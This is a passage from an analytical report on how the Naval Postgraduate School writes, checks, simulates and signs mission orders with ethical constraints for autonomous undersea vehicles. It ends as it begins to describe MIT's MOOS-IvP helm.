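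The researchers would even accept experimental artificial intelligence in individual tactical behaviours, because the orders already provide a next step if a behaviour fails. This safeguard depends on the tactical level reporting the failure correctly. If the tactical software misses a fishing boat and reports that the search succeeded and no constraint was at risk of being broken, the strategic level will move on to the next goal, as its orders require.

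### Building the search-and-sample mission

The group's standard example is an unarmed mission for a UUV. In its simplest form it is a list of five tasks:

1. Search Area A.
2. Take an environmental sample from Area A.
3. Search Area B.
4. Meet a second vehicle in Area C.
5. Return to the recovery position.

A human crew could work from this list alone, but for a UUV out of contact, the writer has to specify what to do next if each task succeeds and if it fails. The tasks then become goals, since the mission can go as planned even if the vehicle fails at or never attempts some of them.

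| Goal | Next step after success | Next step after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Sample Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet second vehicle | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return | Mission complete | Mission abort |

An officer can trace any run through this table by hand. For example, if the search of Area A fails, the vehicle skips the sample, searches Area B, tries to meet the second vehicle, and returns whether or not they meet.

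So far, nothing in the orders stops the vehicle from achieving a goal in a dangerous way. It could search Area A successfully while crossing the path of every ship nearby. The NPS researchers therefore add six constraints:

1. The vehicle keeps its navigational accuracy within acceptable limits.
2. All safety equipment is fully functional.
3. All mission systems are operational.
4. The vehicle stays at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.
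5. The vehicle can detect surface contacts, meaning ships and boats, within 5,000 metres.
6. The vehicle stays at least 1,000 metres from any surface contact it detects.

Constraints 1, 2 and 5 apply to the whole mission. Constraint 3 applies to the two searches and the sampling, and constraint 4 applies to every goal except the return.

The figures in the last two constraints depend on the vehicle's speed. Suppose a ship travelling at speed *V* heads straight for a slower vehicle, which detects it at distance *d* and immediately moves away at speed *v* on the best possible heading. If the ship never turns, the greatest distance by which the vehicle can clear it is

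*m* = *d* × *v* / *V*

With *d* at 5,000 metres, the vehicle needs at least a fifth of the ship's speed to stay 1,000 metres away, which is 4 knots against a 20-knot ship. A slower vehicle could detect every ship at the required range and still break constraint 6, so its orders would need a longer detection range or a shorter standoff. The writer can spot this problem only by knowing the particular vehicle.

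The six limits that the researchers count as ethical constraints all concern equipment, position or distance. They protect other people by preventing collisions and malfunctions, but a civil survey company would want most of them too. None requires the vehicle to decide what a person or ship is, or how much harm an action would justify.

### Why breaking a limit differs from failing a task

The NPS researchers first treated a constraint violation as one more kind of failure. This keeps the orders short and makes the vehicle stop what it is doing. But the right response to a failed task is often wrong for a constraint violation.

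For example, the search of Area A counts as a failure if the vehicle covers the area and finds nothing, and also if it stops because its navigation is becoming unreliable. In both cases the vehicle goes on to search Area B. This makes sense in the first case, but in the second it is a bad idea, because the vehicle will be no better able to keep clear of the shipping lane there.

Brutzman and colleagues therefore proposed a third outcome in 2013, and the group later adopted it. Under three-way branching, the writer names a next step for success, for failure and for a constraint that is about to be broken, so the vehicle reacts before the violation. In the search-and-sample mission, if a constraint stops the first search, the vehicle goes to meet its partner. If a constraint stops the meeting, the vehicle returns home, and if a constraint stops the return, the mission ends in an abort.

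A third outcome also lets an investigator tell from the vehicle's record whether it couldn't find its target or ended the search to avoid a ship. Programmers use a similar technique, called exception handling, to separate unusual conditions from normal results.

The researchers later widened the third outcome. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) wrote that it could mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle can't determine whether it has succeeded. The 2012 paper had counted a timeout as a failure. By 2020 the group called the third outcome an "exception" and used it to send the vehicle to a holding step to await instructions.

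Widening the category brings back part of the original problem. The vehicle may need to move on after a timeout but move away from an approaching ship, and one branch can't do both. The wider category also makes the record less informative, because "exception" no longer shows that a limit was involved. A careful writer would keep timeouts under failure and reserve the third outcome for constraints, unless the vehicle can report which condition triggered it.

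Constraints that apply to the whole mission create another difficulty. If the vehicle permanently loses navigational accuracy, constraint 1 stops the search, then the meeting and finally the return, so the vehicle reaches "mission abort" without having moved. This may be right for a vehicle that could wander into a shipping lane, but "abort" doesn't specify whether it should surface, sink to the bottom or call for help.

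*Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), a plan for recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, gives an unmanned aircraft or surface vehicle a clearer instruction, to halt and await further orders after an unexpected problem. That works beside a ship whose crew can see the vehicle, but it would be a poor last step for a submerged vehicle that no one can reach or a surface vehicle drifting in traffic.

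Evidence for three-way branching comes from simulation. The researchers tested missions with success and failure branches on the Aries vehicle in Monterey Bay, but the idea of a third branch came later. By 2020, they had demonstrated it in a simulated sailor-overboard mission that people acted out with the software. The demonstration shows that the logic runs as intended when someone supplies the right outcome, but not how often a vehicle at sea would supply it.

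### The Mission Execution Automaton

The NPS researchers give these orders a mathematical form so that software can run and check them. They call it a Mission Execution Automaton, and define it as

*M* = (*Q*, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, *b*, δ, γ, *q*₀, *F*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *M* is the automaton itself.
- *Q* is its finite set of states. In the example, these are the five goals plus "mission complete" and "mission abort".
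- Γᵢ is the set of commands it can send to the tactical level, such as "search Area A".
- Γᵣ is the finite set of responses it can receive, here success, failure and constraint.
- *b* is a blank command, which starts no behaviour. No response follows, so the automaton stays in its current state.
- δ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of current state and response.
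- γ is the function that gives the command belonging to each state.
- *q*₀ is the starting state, here Goal 1.
- *F* is the set of final states, in which the mission is over.

The two functions have the forms

δ: (*Q* \ *F*) × Γᵣ → *Q*
γ: *Q* → Γᵢ

where *Q* \ *F* means every state except the final ones. To include constraints, the researchers add a set *C* containing all of them and a function τ that picks out the ones that apply in each state. For any state *q*, τ(*q*) is a subset of *C*, and the automaton passes those constraints to the tactical level along with the command.

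A run of the example begins in state 1. The automaton looks up γ(1), sends the command "search Area A" and waits. The rest of the row is

δ(1, success) = 2
δ(1, failure) = 3
δ(1, constraint) = 4

If the tactical level responds with "constraint", the automaton moves to state 4 and sends the command to meet the second vehicle. It repeats this cycle until it reaches a final state.

The automaton generalizes the Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer in which a simple controller reads from and writes to a tape. The NPS version replaces the tape with an outside agent, which may be a vehicle, a simulator or a person typing answers, so the same orders can be used for a rehearsal with a person and for a real mission.

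Because δ covers every non-final state and every response, the orders always give the vehicle a next step. With five goals and three responses, the writer must fill in 15 entries, but completing them all doesn't guarantee that each one is wise. Brutzman and colleagues recommend the automaton partly because it allows for "unforeseen runtime contingencies". This is true only in a limited sense, in that the vehicle can deal with an unforeseen event if its tactical software correctly sorts the event into one of three categories.

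The automaton's next step also depends only on its present state and the latest response, not on what happened earlier. Brutzman and colleagues ask in their 2012 paper why a vehicle that fails to get a sample in Area A should go home when it could try Area B. To allow this, the writer would need two versions of the Area B goal, one for a vehicle that already has a sample and one for a vehicle that doesn't. Each further yes-or-no fact that the orders depend on can double the number of states. Orders that respond to a mission's history can therefore soon become too long for an officer to follow, which breaks the first of the three requirements.

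### One goal in English and in code

In structured English, the first goal with all three branches would read:

> Goal 1. Search Area A. If the search succeeds, go to Goal 2. If it fails, go to Goal 3. If a constraint is about to be broken, go to Goal 4.

The machine-readable counterpart uses the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which the NPS researchers built on XML, a widely used text format that labels each piece of data. Brutzman and colleagues give this simplified form from before they adopted the third branch:

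```
<Goal area="A" id="goal1">
    <Search nextOnSucceed="goal2" nextOnFail="goal3"/>
</Goal>
```

An officer who isn't a programmer can match each part of the code to the English. The full language adds the details the vehicle needs. For example, one version of the goal sets a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres, a range of depths and a required detection probability of 0.8, but leaves the route to the tactical level.

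The language has a small, fixed vocabulary of goals, including search, patrol, rendezvous, jam, demolish and attack. It treats attack like any other goal, so any extra caution has to come from the constraints the writer attaches. Standard software can check an order's form, so it can reject a misspelled command, but it will accept a correctly written order to search the wrong area. Checking whether orders are complete and consistent also requires an ontology, a logical vocabulary of missions.

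Even when an order's English and code match, people and machines can interpret a word in it differently. If a search requires a detection probability of 0.8, it succeeds once the vehicle has covered the area thoroughly enough, even if it finds nothing. In another NPS treatment of the same goal, the search succeeds only when the vehicle finds its object. If Area A is empty, the vehicle would start sampling under the first meaning and go to Area B under the second. The writer should therefore define success for each goal separately.

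The group's own papers show how easily English and code diverge. The 2012 version of the mission had two constraints written in English. If the vehicle could not ethically search Area A, it was to go to Goal 4, the meeting. If it could not ethically carry out Goal 3, 4 or 5, it was to abort the mission. Brutzman and colleagues' code also aborts the mission if the vehicle cannot ethically carry out Goal 2, a case the English leaves out. In their printed test log, the vehicle goes from the forbidden search of Area A to Area B, although both the English and the code require it to go to the meeting.

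The log may come from an earlier version of the code, and no real vehicle was involved. But the researchers had reviewed every test sequence and agreed that the code was correct, and they printed the same log beside the same constraint in their 2013 paper. If experts can overlook this mismatch in a mission with five goals, a navy should be reluctant to rely on careful reading alone. The mismatch also supports the NPS researchers' later requirement that the vehicle run the same orders the operator approves.

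That requirement is still hard to meet across a mixed fleet. The researchers want software to convert their command language into the native code of many different vehicles, and each converter could change the meaning of an order. A navy would have to test each converter as thoroughly as any behaviour it trusts, or build vehicles that run the command language directly.

### Limits without a yes-or-no answer

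Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint to have a yes-or-no answer that a supervising person, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors can determine.

Even distances need some work before they meet this standard. Suppose a vehicle's estimates of range have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 metres. To be 95 per cent confident that a ship is more than 1,000 metres away, it needs an estimate of at least

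1,000 + 1.645 × 100 ≈ 1,165 metres

The writer has to choose the confidence level, and so decide how much risk to impose on the ship's crew. Constraint 1 needs a number too, since the vehicle can't compare its position error with "acceptable limits". Constraint 5 is even harder, because a vehicle that has tested its sonar and measured the noise around it still can't count the quiet boats it has failed to detect.

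An order to avoid excessive harm poses a deeper problem because the civilian harm and military advantage that a commander must weigh under proportionality have no common unit, and the acceptable balance changes with the situation. Brutzman and colleagues require determinable answers, but in the same paper they call these considerations "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable".

They also claim, too strongly, that the precision of unmanned weapons "largely guarantees" better compliance with proportionality than conventional alternatives. Precision helps a weapon hit the intended ship and spare the one beside it, but it doesn't establish whether sinking the intended ship is worth the lives of civilians aboard. Sparrow and Lucas are more cautious and leave open whether armed vehicles can respect distinction and proportionality.

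Orders can get around this problem by using a measurable condition instead. They might forbid an attack if any other vessel is within 2,000 metres of the target. A vehicle can check this, but the rule may give the wrong result. It would forbid an important and lawful attack because an empty barge was nearby, and would permit an attack on an isolated ship carrying hundreds of civilians.

A better approach is for a person to judge proportionality beforehand and write the conditions that judgement depends on into the constraints. A commander might decide that destroying a particular minelayer at its pier is justified at night, when the pier is empty. The vehicle would then check the ship's identity, the time and whether other craft are nearby, and would not attack if any of these differed from what the commander had assumed. The vehicle itself would never weigh lives against military advantage.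 This approach suits a fixed target much better than a pursuit, where conditions may change too often for anyone to judge them in advance.

The third option is to require an authorized person's approval for each attack, instead of having the vehicle judge whether the harm would be excessive. Nobody can measure whether harm is excessive, but the vehicle can check with certainty whether it has approval. If it is out of contact and has no approval, it may not attack.

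The early NPS tests used a version of this third option. Before each task in the 2012 simulation, the software prompted a human tester to say whether ethical execution was possible, then followed the branch for that answer. The tests therefore showed only that software can act on an ethical judgement a person has made. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that encoding such judgements for a robot could not be expected to match human results. They suggest that even primitive constraints may be better than none, but leave the question open until there is operational experience to judge by.

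A clear yes-or-no answer can also be wrong. In one of the group's later scenarios, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. A vehicle following a constraint that permits attack only on sources of warship signals would get a definite yes and attack the hospital ship, which its orders were meant to prevent.

Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* describes the project's overall aim as giving commanders confidence that vehicles will do what they are told and will not do what is forbidden. The method is a practical way to pursue this for distances, depths, places and times, but for harm it works only to the extent that people have already turned their judgement into conditions the vehicle can check.

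### When two constraints conflict

Under the NPS method, a vehicle may continue with a goal only while every constraint on it holds. The constraints are not ranked by importance. This is simple and usually safe, because any one of them can stop a dangerous action. It works less well when no action would satisfy them all.

The search-and-sample mission contains such a case. Suppose the vehicle is searching 30 metres down, close to a shipping lane, and its position estimate is getting worse. It could surface for a satellite fix, but constraint 4 requires it to stay at least 20 metres deep there. If it stays down, it will soon break constraint 1. Stopping the search doesn't help, because the vehicle still has to choose a depth.

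Under the published branches, the vehicle would give up the search and turn to the meeting with the second vehicle, where both constraints still apply. It would then move on to the return, where constraint 4 no longer applies. The orders would now permit it to surface beside the shipping lane, which they had forbidden a moment earlier. Perhaps surfacing there is the best available choice, but nobody decided that it was. The orders permit it because the writer left the return out of constraint 4, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

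The writer could prevent this by adding a goal for the vehicle to move away from the lane while submerged and surface for a fix once it was very likely clear. The limit on navigational accuracy would be temporarily looser during the move. The writer would be deciding in advance that, for a short time, an uncertain position is less dangerous than surfacing in traffic. Someone with experience of those waters can make that decision and defend it later.

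Another solution is to let the vehicle report which constraint is in danger of being violated. The automaton's definition allows this, since Γᵣ can be any finite set of responses. With a separate response for each of the six constraints, a goal could have eight outcomes, and five goals would need up to 40 next steps instead of 15. If the vehicle also had to distinguish all 63 combinations of endangered constraints, the five goals would need up to 325 next steps, far more than an officer could be expected to understand.

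A ranking of constraints would be shorter. It might put the safety of other vessels above that of the UUV, and both above finishing the search. But a fixed ranking puts avoiding even a remote chance of harm to people above preventing the near-certain loss of the UUV, which a commander may not always want.

Adding goals for the most likely conflicts keeps the orders readable, if the writer can find those conflicts. Six constraints make 15 pairs, so a planning team can check each pair for situations where the vehicle could not satisfy both. The team could still miss a conflict that arises only when three constraints apply together.

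## Checking the orders before launch

After writing a vehicle's goals, branches and constraints, a planning team has to find its own mistakes before launch, because they may be impossible to correct once the vehicle has dived. The NPS researchers use five checks. Software checks the form of the orders, a person rehearses them by playing the vehicle, and a logic program checks them for contradictions. A simulator then runs the orders on a model of the vehicle, and finally a real vehicle runs them at sea. The early checks take little effort and can cover every case of a narrow kind, while the later ones are closer to real conditions but can only sample them.

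### Checking the form

The Autonomous Vehicle Command Language has a schema, a file that specifies which elements an order may contain, how they nest and what values they may take. Standard software compares each order with the schema and reports errors such as a goal in the wrong place, a word where a number belongs or a value outside its allowed range.

An NPS draft of the order to search Area A contains one error that this check could catch and one that it would miss. The code labels one coordinate "latitude" and the other "y", which the software would report if the schema requires "longitude". The accompanying English gives a search depth of 25 to 50 metres, but the code allows 25 to 75. The software would accept this because 75 metres is a valid depth. Navies keep friendly submarines apart partly by depth, so an extra 25 metres could put the vehicle in water that a commander has assigned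 to another boat. The officer who approves the orders therefore has to read the numbers in the code itself.

### Rehearsing with a person as the vehicle

In a rehearsal, a program steps through the orders while a tester supplies the outcomes. The program displays a message that the search of Area A has begun, and the tester enters whether it ended in success, failure or a constraint. The program then displays the next goal, and this continues until the mission ends. In one NPS version, the program is only 14 lines of code and the orders for the search-and-sample mission are 28 lines, so there is little code in which a programming error could go unnoticed.

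At sea the program will take the same branches as in rehearsal, if the vehicle reports the same outcomes.

How much rehearsal a mission needs depends on how many ways it can unfold. Let *R*(*g*) be the number of complete runs that start from goal *g*. Each outcome leads either to another goal or to the end of the mission, so

*R*(*g*) = the sum of *R*(next step) over all outcomes of *g*

where each ending counts as 1. It is easiest to work backwards from the last goal.

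| Goal | After success | After failure | After constraint | Runs from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Return | Complete | Abort | Abort | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 4. Meet second vehicle | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| 2. Sample Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 27 + 3 + 3 = 33 |
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | 33 + 27 + 9 = 69 |

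With only success and failure, the same mission has 10 branches and 18 runs. The third outcome raises these to 15 branches and 69 runs. The researchers don't report these totals, which are calculated from the mission's branches. The group's test logs show where a constraint leads from Goals 1, 4 and 5, but the constraint branches for Goals 2 and 3 are assumptions. If a constraint during the search of Area B sent the vehicle straight home, there would be 57 runs.

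A tester who spent a minute on each run could play all 69 in a little over an hour. But a chain of ten goals, where all three outcomes of each goal lead to the next, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. Playing them all at the same pace would take 123 eight-hour days.

Checking only whether the software follows the orders takes far fewer runs. The next step depends only on the current goal and its outcome, so trying each branch once is enough. Six well-chosen runs cover all 15 branches of the five-goal mission, and three cover all 30 branches of the ten-goal chain.

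Judging whether the orders are sensible takes more work, because the same step can be reasonable after one series of events and foolish after another. Of the 69 runs, 23 end in "mission complete", but the vehicle brings back a sample in only nine of those 23, and in another six it achieves nothing except getting home. "Mission complete" means only that the vehicle has returned, and an officer who takes it to mean more could be badly misled. Rehearsal is a good way to discover this before launch.

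Rehearsal helps only if someone compares the results with the orders. The NPS researchers' mismatched test log, in which the vehicle went to Area B instead of the meeting its orders specified, came from such a rehearsal. A program could make the comparison without fatigue. In their 2020 study, Brutzman and colleagues describe a simple routine that shows how to run every sequence of choices, but they leave automatic testing of all their missions to future work.

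The researchers also wrote the search-and-sample mission in a different programming language, inside a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use, and got matching results. This is good evidence that the program steps through orders correctly, but not that the orders are good, because both versions contain the same orders.

Rehearsal also does not test the vehicle's sensing, because the tester decides when the search has "failed". A real vehicle has to detect failure from its sensor data.

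### Loops and searches that might never end

A mission without loops visits each goal at most once, so the five-goal mission ends after at most five goals. If the orders instead sent the vehicle back to Goal 1 whenever the search of Area A failed, the search could fail any number of times, and nobody could rehearse every possible run. The NPS researchers therefore forbid loops in the mission orders. They also forbid goals that no branch leads to and goals that have no way out.

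This rule is hard to keep because much naval work is repetitive. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues wrote orders for longer missions and found that some needed loops. They would allow a loop if something is certain to end it, such as a maximum number of repeats, a deadline, low power, damage, a danger to friendly forces or an order from a person. They had not yet worked out how to express all these conditions in the command language.

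Limiting the number of repeats keeps the runs countable, because the writer can replace the loop with separate copies of the goal. Allowing three attempts at Area A turns five goals into seven and 69 runs into 153, which is still manageable. But a vehicle that checks on a lifeboat every ten minutes for a day would need 144 copies, and no officer would read through them.

The search inside a goal is a different problem. One of the group's examples is a depth-first search, in which the vehicle treats an area as a grid of cells and works through it as follows:

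1. It moves into a neighbouring cell that it has not explored.
2. It looks for the target there, and reports success if it finds it.
3. If it doesn't, it moves on to another unexplored cell.
4. If it can't reach one, it backs up to the previous cell and marks the one it has just left as an obstacle.
5. If it runs out of cells, it reports failure.

This method depends on loops. It always finishes on a finite grid, but nobody can test it on every possible seabed. If each cell in a 10 by 10 grid is either clear or blocked, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion maps a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

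No general method can prove every computer program correct, which the researchers say partly explains the difficulty. This matters less here than they suggest, because a mathematician can prove that this particular search method works on any finite grid. It is much harder to show that the vehicle's code carries out the method correctly and that its sonar can tell a clear cell from a blocked one. The researchers settled for testing every branch in the search's flow chart, using runs that ended in success, failure and a constraint.

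A time limit contains the part of the problem that could otherwise hold up the whole mission. The tactical level has a clock, and if a search goes on too long, it reports failure and the mission takes the branch for that outcome. The writer can also work out the longest time the mission could take. Suppose the limits are 6 hours for each search, 1 for the sample, 2 for the meeting and 5 for the return. The longest route includes all five goals, so the mission will end within

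6 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 5 = 20 hours

If the battery lasts only 18 hours, the writer knows before launch that the orders need to change.

The clock has to run separately from the search software, because a frozen program can't report its own failure. A time limit also can't prevent a search from ending on time with a false report, or from taking the vehicle into a fishing net in the first ten minutes.

### Looking for contradictions with an ontology

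The next check uses the group's Mission Execution Ontology, which defines missions, goals, constraints and vehicles and how they can relate to each other. The researchers wrote it in a description logic, a formal language limited enough for software to check reliably. A program called a reasoner combines the ontology's rules with the facts of a particular mission and reports anything that doesn't fit.

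Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, a set of conference slides, gives the first rule as

Mission ⊑ ∀startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1 startsWith.Goal

The symbol ⊑ means that everything on its left fits the description on its right, and ⊓ means "and". The rule therefore requires each mission to start with exactly one goal and nothing else. Other rules require a mission to include at least one goal, allow each outcome at most one next goal, and apply any constraint on the mission to all the goals in it.

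Three rules about order show how this kind of check exposes a mistake. Any goal that comes immediately after another "follows" it. If Goal B follows Goal A and Goal C follows Goal B, then Goal C follows Goal A. No goal may follow itself.

Suppose a writer decides that if the search of Area B fails, the vehicle should try Area A again, and changes the failure branch of Goal 3 to lead to Goal 1. The form is correct and every branch still has a next step, so the first check finds nothing wrong. But the rules give:

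1. Goal 3 follows Goal 1, because the vehicle goes there if the first search fails.
2. Goal 1 follows Goal 3, because of the new branch.
3. Goal 1 therefore follows itself, which the rules forbid.

The writer has accidentally created a loop. The researchers could not state the last rule in the ontology, so they check it with a small program that runs alongside the reasoner. This is a good solution, but a mission that passes the reasoner's check alone could still contain a loop.

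A more serious gap concerns whether the vehicle can obey its orders at all. The researchers want two rules that would let a vehicle perform a mission only if it can recognize every constraint on that mission and achieve every goal. Together, these rules would enforce the requirement that orders contain only what the vehicle can handle. But Brutzman's slides mark both as "Cannot be expressed in DL" (description logic).

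The ontology can express the first rule only in reverse, as "if a vehicle can perform a mission, it can recognize all the mission's constraints." This is dangerous if used carelessly. If a planner enters the claim that a vehicle can perform the search-and-sample mission, the reasoner will infer that the vehicle can detect ships at 5,000 metres, even if it has no suitable sonar.

A related problem is that the reasoner does not treat something as false just because nobody has entered it, so it finds no contradiction when there is no record that a vehicle can detect ships. The planning team can get around this with a query, which is a search of the stored facts. The query would list every constraint on the mission that this vehicle has no recorded way to test, and the team would cancel the launch if the list wasn't empty. The records could still be wrong if the trials behind them were poor.

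The rules also allow a goal to have no next step for some outcome, because they require at most one. A writer could therefore forget a constraint branch without causing a contradiction. One of the group's queries lists each goal with its branches, so a reader may notice the omission.

The ontology contains the names of constraints and the goals they apply to, but it does not model the sea. The reasoner therefore treats staying 20 metres deep near a shipping lane and surfacing to correct a poor position estimate as two separate constraints on the search, and can't detect that they can conflict. It still takes a person who knows the vehicle, or a simulation that happens to put it in that situation, to find the conflict.

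### The 2020 study and its simulations

Brutzman and colleagues combined these checks into a method with three steps:

1. Write the orders in a form that people can understand and machines can read.
2. Test them for logical coherence with the ontology.
3. Run them in simulation, to see whether a vehicle could carry them out.

If the team finds a problem at any step, it revises the orders and repeats the process. The researchers developed the method on four missions of increasing difficulty and proposed a qualification level for each, much as a sailor must qualify for a job on a ship.

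| Mission | What makes it harder | Proposed level |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a sailor overboard | Basic branches, close to the ship | Basic |
| Tracking a lifeboat | Long distances and repeated tasks | Intermediate |
| Stopping a pirate attack | Possible loss of contact, and the use of force | Advanced |
| Responding to a decoy on a hospital ship | An enemy that deceives the vehicle's sensors | Operational standard |

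The missions are a sensible choice because each one tests the method in a new way. The levels are less useful as they stand because they describe tasks and conditions without setting an acceptable error rate. Recovering nine dummies out of ten is evidence of a vehicle's ability, but a navy would still have to decide whether nine is enough.

The simulator, the AUV Workbench, models how water acts on a vehicle as it moves in three dimensions and turns about three axes. In one simulated mission, the vehicle planned a path around forbidden areas, reached its search area and then worked out a search pattern. Simulation can reveal problems that no logical check would find, such as a vehicle that turns too widely to stay out of a forbidden area, or a current that makes the return trip take too long.

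A simulation can also provide many runs cheaply, which matters for rare errors. Suppose a vehicle wrongly reports success with probability *p* on each search, and the searches are independent. The chance of seeing no error in *n* searches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below *p*, a team therefore needs a clean record over at least

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

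searches. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 2,995 searches without a single error. A simulator might manage this in days, while a vehicle making one search a day at sea would need more than eight years.

However, the result applies only to the simulated sea. If the model always gives the vehicle the exact positions of nearby ships, a million successful runs won't show how the vehicle performs with a noisy sonar. A team has to build realistic errors into the model, and it needs measurements from the real sea to know what those errors are.

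The group had not finished its own tests in 2020. According to the study, simulation was advancing steadily, but all the missions still needed demonstrations of the full method. Brutzman's slides from that September mark the sailor-overboard simulation as an update in progress. An undated Naval Postgraduate School project page describes simulation playback of several scenarios, which suggests that the work continued.

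The study's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that people can keep control of unmanned systems over long distances and long periods, even when an enemy disrupts communications. The researchers showed that people can write orders for such missions in a form that software can check and run. Trials would still need to test whether a vehicle would follow those orders in the presence of a real enemy.

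### What Phoenix and Aries tested

The NPS researchers have taken two vehicles to sea with software based on the Rational Behavior Model. They tested one of them, Phoenix, first in a swimming pool and then in a test tank, where it could use its thrusters to manoeuvre in a small space while a person monitored it through a cable. They added a navigation system and a second computer for the mission software before taking it into Monterey Bay in the mid-1990s.

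All of Phoenix's missions in the water succeeded, and the team never lost it at sea. This is a good record for an experimental vehicle, but it is little evidence of how the design handles failure. Phoenix followed a script of mission phases and had no alternative next step if a phase failed. If its logic program could not find a way to satisfy the whole mission, it aborted.

Aries, which followed in the early 2000s, was about eight feet long and could run longer missions. It had no sideways thrusters, so the team couldn't test it extensively in the tank, which gave them a reason to build the AUV Workbench. Aries's operators could choose what it would do next after a success or a failure.

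Brutzman and colleagues write that they proved Aries' missions correct "by exhaustion of all possible outcomes". That claim is reasonable for the branches, since a person or a program can check them all. It can't be true of the vehicle's behaviour within each goal, because nobody can test a search, for example, on every seabed. The sea trials added evidence that the software, hardware and branches worked together in the conditions the team met.

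Both vehicles predate the ethical constraints and the ontology. The researchers began to see a need for the constraints only in the early 2010s, and the ontology's original design dates from October 2014. The vehicles' trials therefore couldn't test whether a vehicle could notice that it was about to break a limit.

A trial of that ability would need to create the situations the constraints are meant for. To test the rule to stay 1,000 metres from other vessels, a team could send a boat towards the vehicle many times, from different directions and in different sea conditions. The boat would record its own position by satellite, so the team could compare the true distance with the distance the vehicle reported. By the same calculation as before, 59 approaches without a miss would support a claim that the vehicle misses fewer than one boat in twenty. To claim fewer than one in a hundred, the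 team would need 299 approaches without a miss, which would take about two months at five a day.

The team would also have to count false alarms. A vehicle that abandons its search whenever it detects a whale would never break the 1,000-metre rule, but it would be useless. The worst failures may leave the least evidence, because the log is usually lost when a vehicle sinks. A team that analyses only recovered logs will therefore overestimate how safe the vehicle is.

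In 2020, Brutzman still listed experiments at sea as a next step. He proposed many tests in realistic virtual environments, followed by field experiments and exercises on the navy's undersea ranges. Commanders and sailors, not just engineers, would then decide whether a vehicle was qualified. This order is sound because each stage can correct the assumptions of the one before it.

### Orders that are consistent but wrong

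According to *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the Naval Postgraduate School project's public repository, logical validation aims to ensure that orders are coherent, precise, unambiguous and free of internal contradictions. An order can have all of these valuable qualities and still be wrong.

For the hospital-ship mission, the group wrote one set of orders for the enemy who plants the decoy, one for a defender who is fooled into attacking the hospital ship, and one for a defender who checks first and holds fire. Brutzman's slides show the same query listing the branches of all three. The second set leads to what the researchers call a war crime, but it has goals and branches like any other. Its flaw is that it lets the vehicle attack on too little evidence, and a person has to know that before any software can check for it.

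Simpler mistakes can also pass every check. Suppose the writer enters the wrong coordinates and puts Area A inside a marine preserve. The coordinates are valid, so the schema accepts them. The rehearsal program describes a search of "Area A" without showing where it is, and the reasoner finds no contradiction. The simulated vehicle searches the area successfully, unless someone has included the preserve in the simulation. A sea trial in Monterey Bay would test the vehicle's ability to search but not this order. An officer who looked at Area A on a chart would probably see the problem at once, so a rehearsal should display the chart.

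Queries can help find some errors of omission. Brutzman and colleagues suggest using them to check whether a mission satisfies tactical policies and rules of engagement. A navy could keep a standard set of queries, based on its own rules and past mistakes, and run it on every mission. One query might list each goal that lacks the constraint on shipping lanes. For the search-and-sample mission, it would return Goal 5, the trip home. The exemption may be right, since the vehicle might have to cross a lane to reach its recovery position, but the writer would have to give a reason for it. But a query can only look for a kind of omission that someone has already thought of.

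The officer who approves the mission makes the final judgement. As a practical test, Brutzman and colleagues propose asking whether that officer can say that they understand the mission and that their own team could carry it out. If not, the orders probably need more work. The test is better grounds for rejecting confusing orders than for trusting clear ones. An officer can fully understand an order to search Area A without knowing that a fishing fleet has moved there since the team drew the chart.

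After approval, the navy has to make sure that the vehicle receives the same orders. The 2020 study recommends a digital signature, made from the file's contents with the officer's private key. If anyone changes even one depth or branch, the signature no longer matches, and the vehicle can refuse the orders. The signature covers only the file that the officer signed, so it can't reveal an error in converting that file into the vehicle's own code. The navy would need to rehearse the converted version too and have the officer sign it.

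## Keeping the vehicle within limits while it chooses its own actions

Signed orders give a vehicle its next goal but don't steer it. While the vehicle searches Area A, its onboard software has to keep choosing a heading, a speed and, under water, a depth, for hours at a time. These choices determine whether the vehicle stays 1,000 metres from other vessels. The NPS researchers leave them to the tactical level and rely on it to report when the vehicle is about to break a constraint.

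MOOS-IvP, open-source software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a well-documented example of how a vehicle can choose its own actions while staying within limits. It compares possible actions using interval programming, the "IvP" in its name.

### Competing behaviours

The part of MOOS-IvP that steers is the helm. It runs several behaviours, which are small programs that each handle one concern. In lecture slides, Benjamin (2026) describes a cycle that the helm repeats throughout a mission:

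1. The helm works out the current mode, such as searching or returning, and which behaviours should run in it.
2. Each behaviour rates the possible actions.
3. A solver finds the action with the best combined rating.
4. The helm passes that action on to the lower-level controls.

An action is usually a heading and a speed, and a lab exercise from MIT adds depth for underwater vehicles. A later lecture (Benjamin, 2026) covers behaviours for reaching a waypoint, loitering, holding position, staying within a range of depths and avoiding obstacles.

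Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, give the general rule for combining the ratings. The helm chooses the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

*w*₁*f*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*a*)

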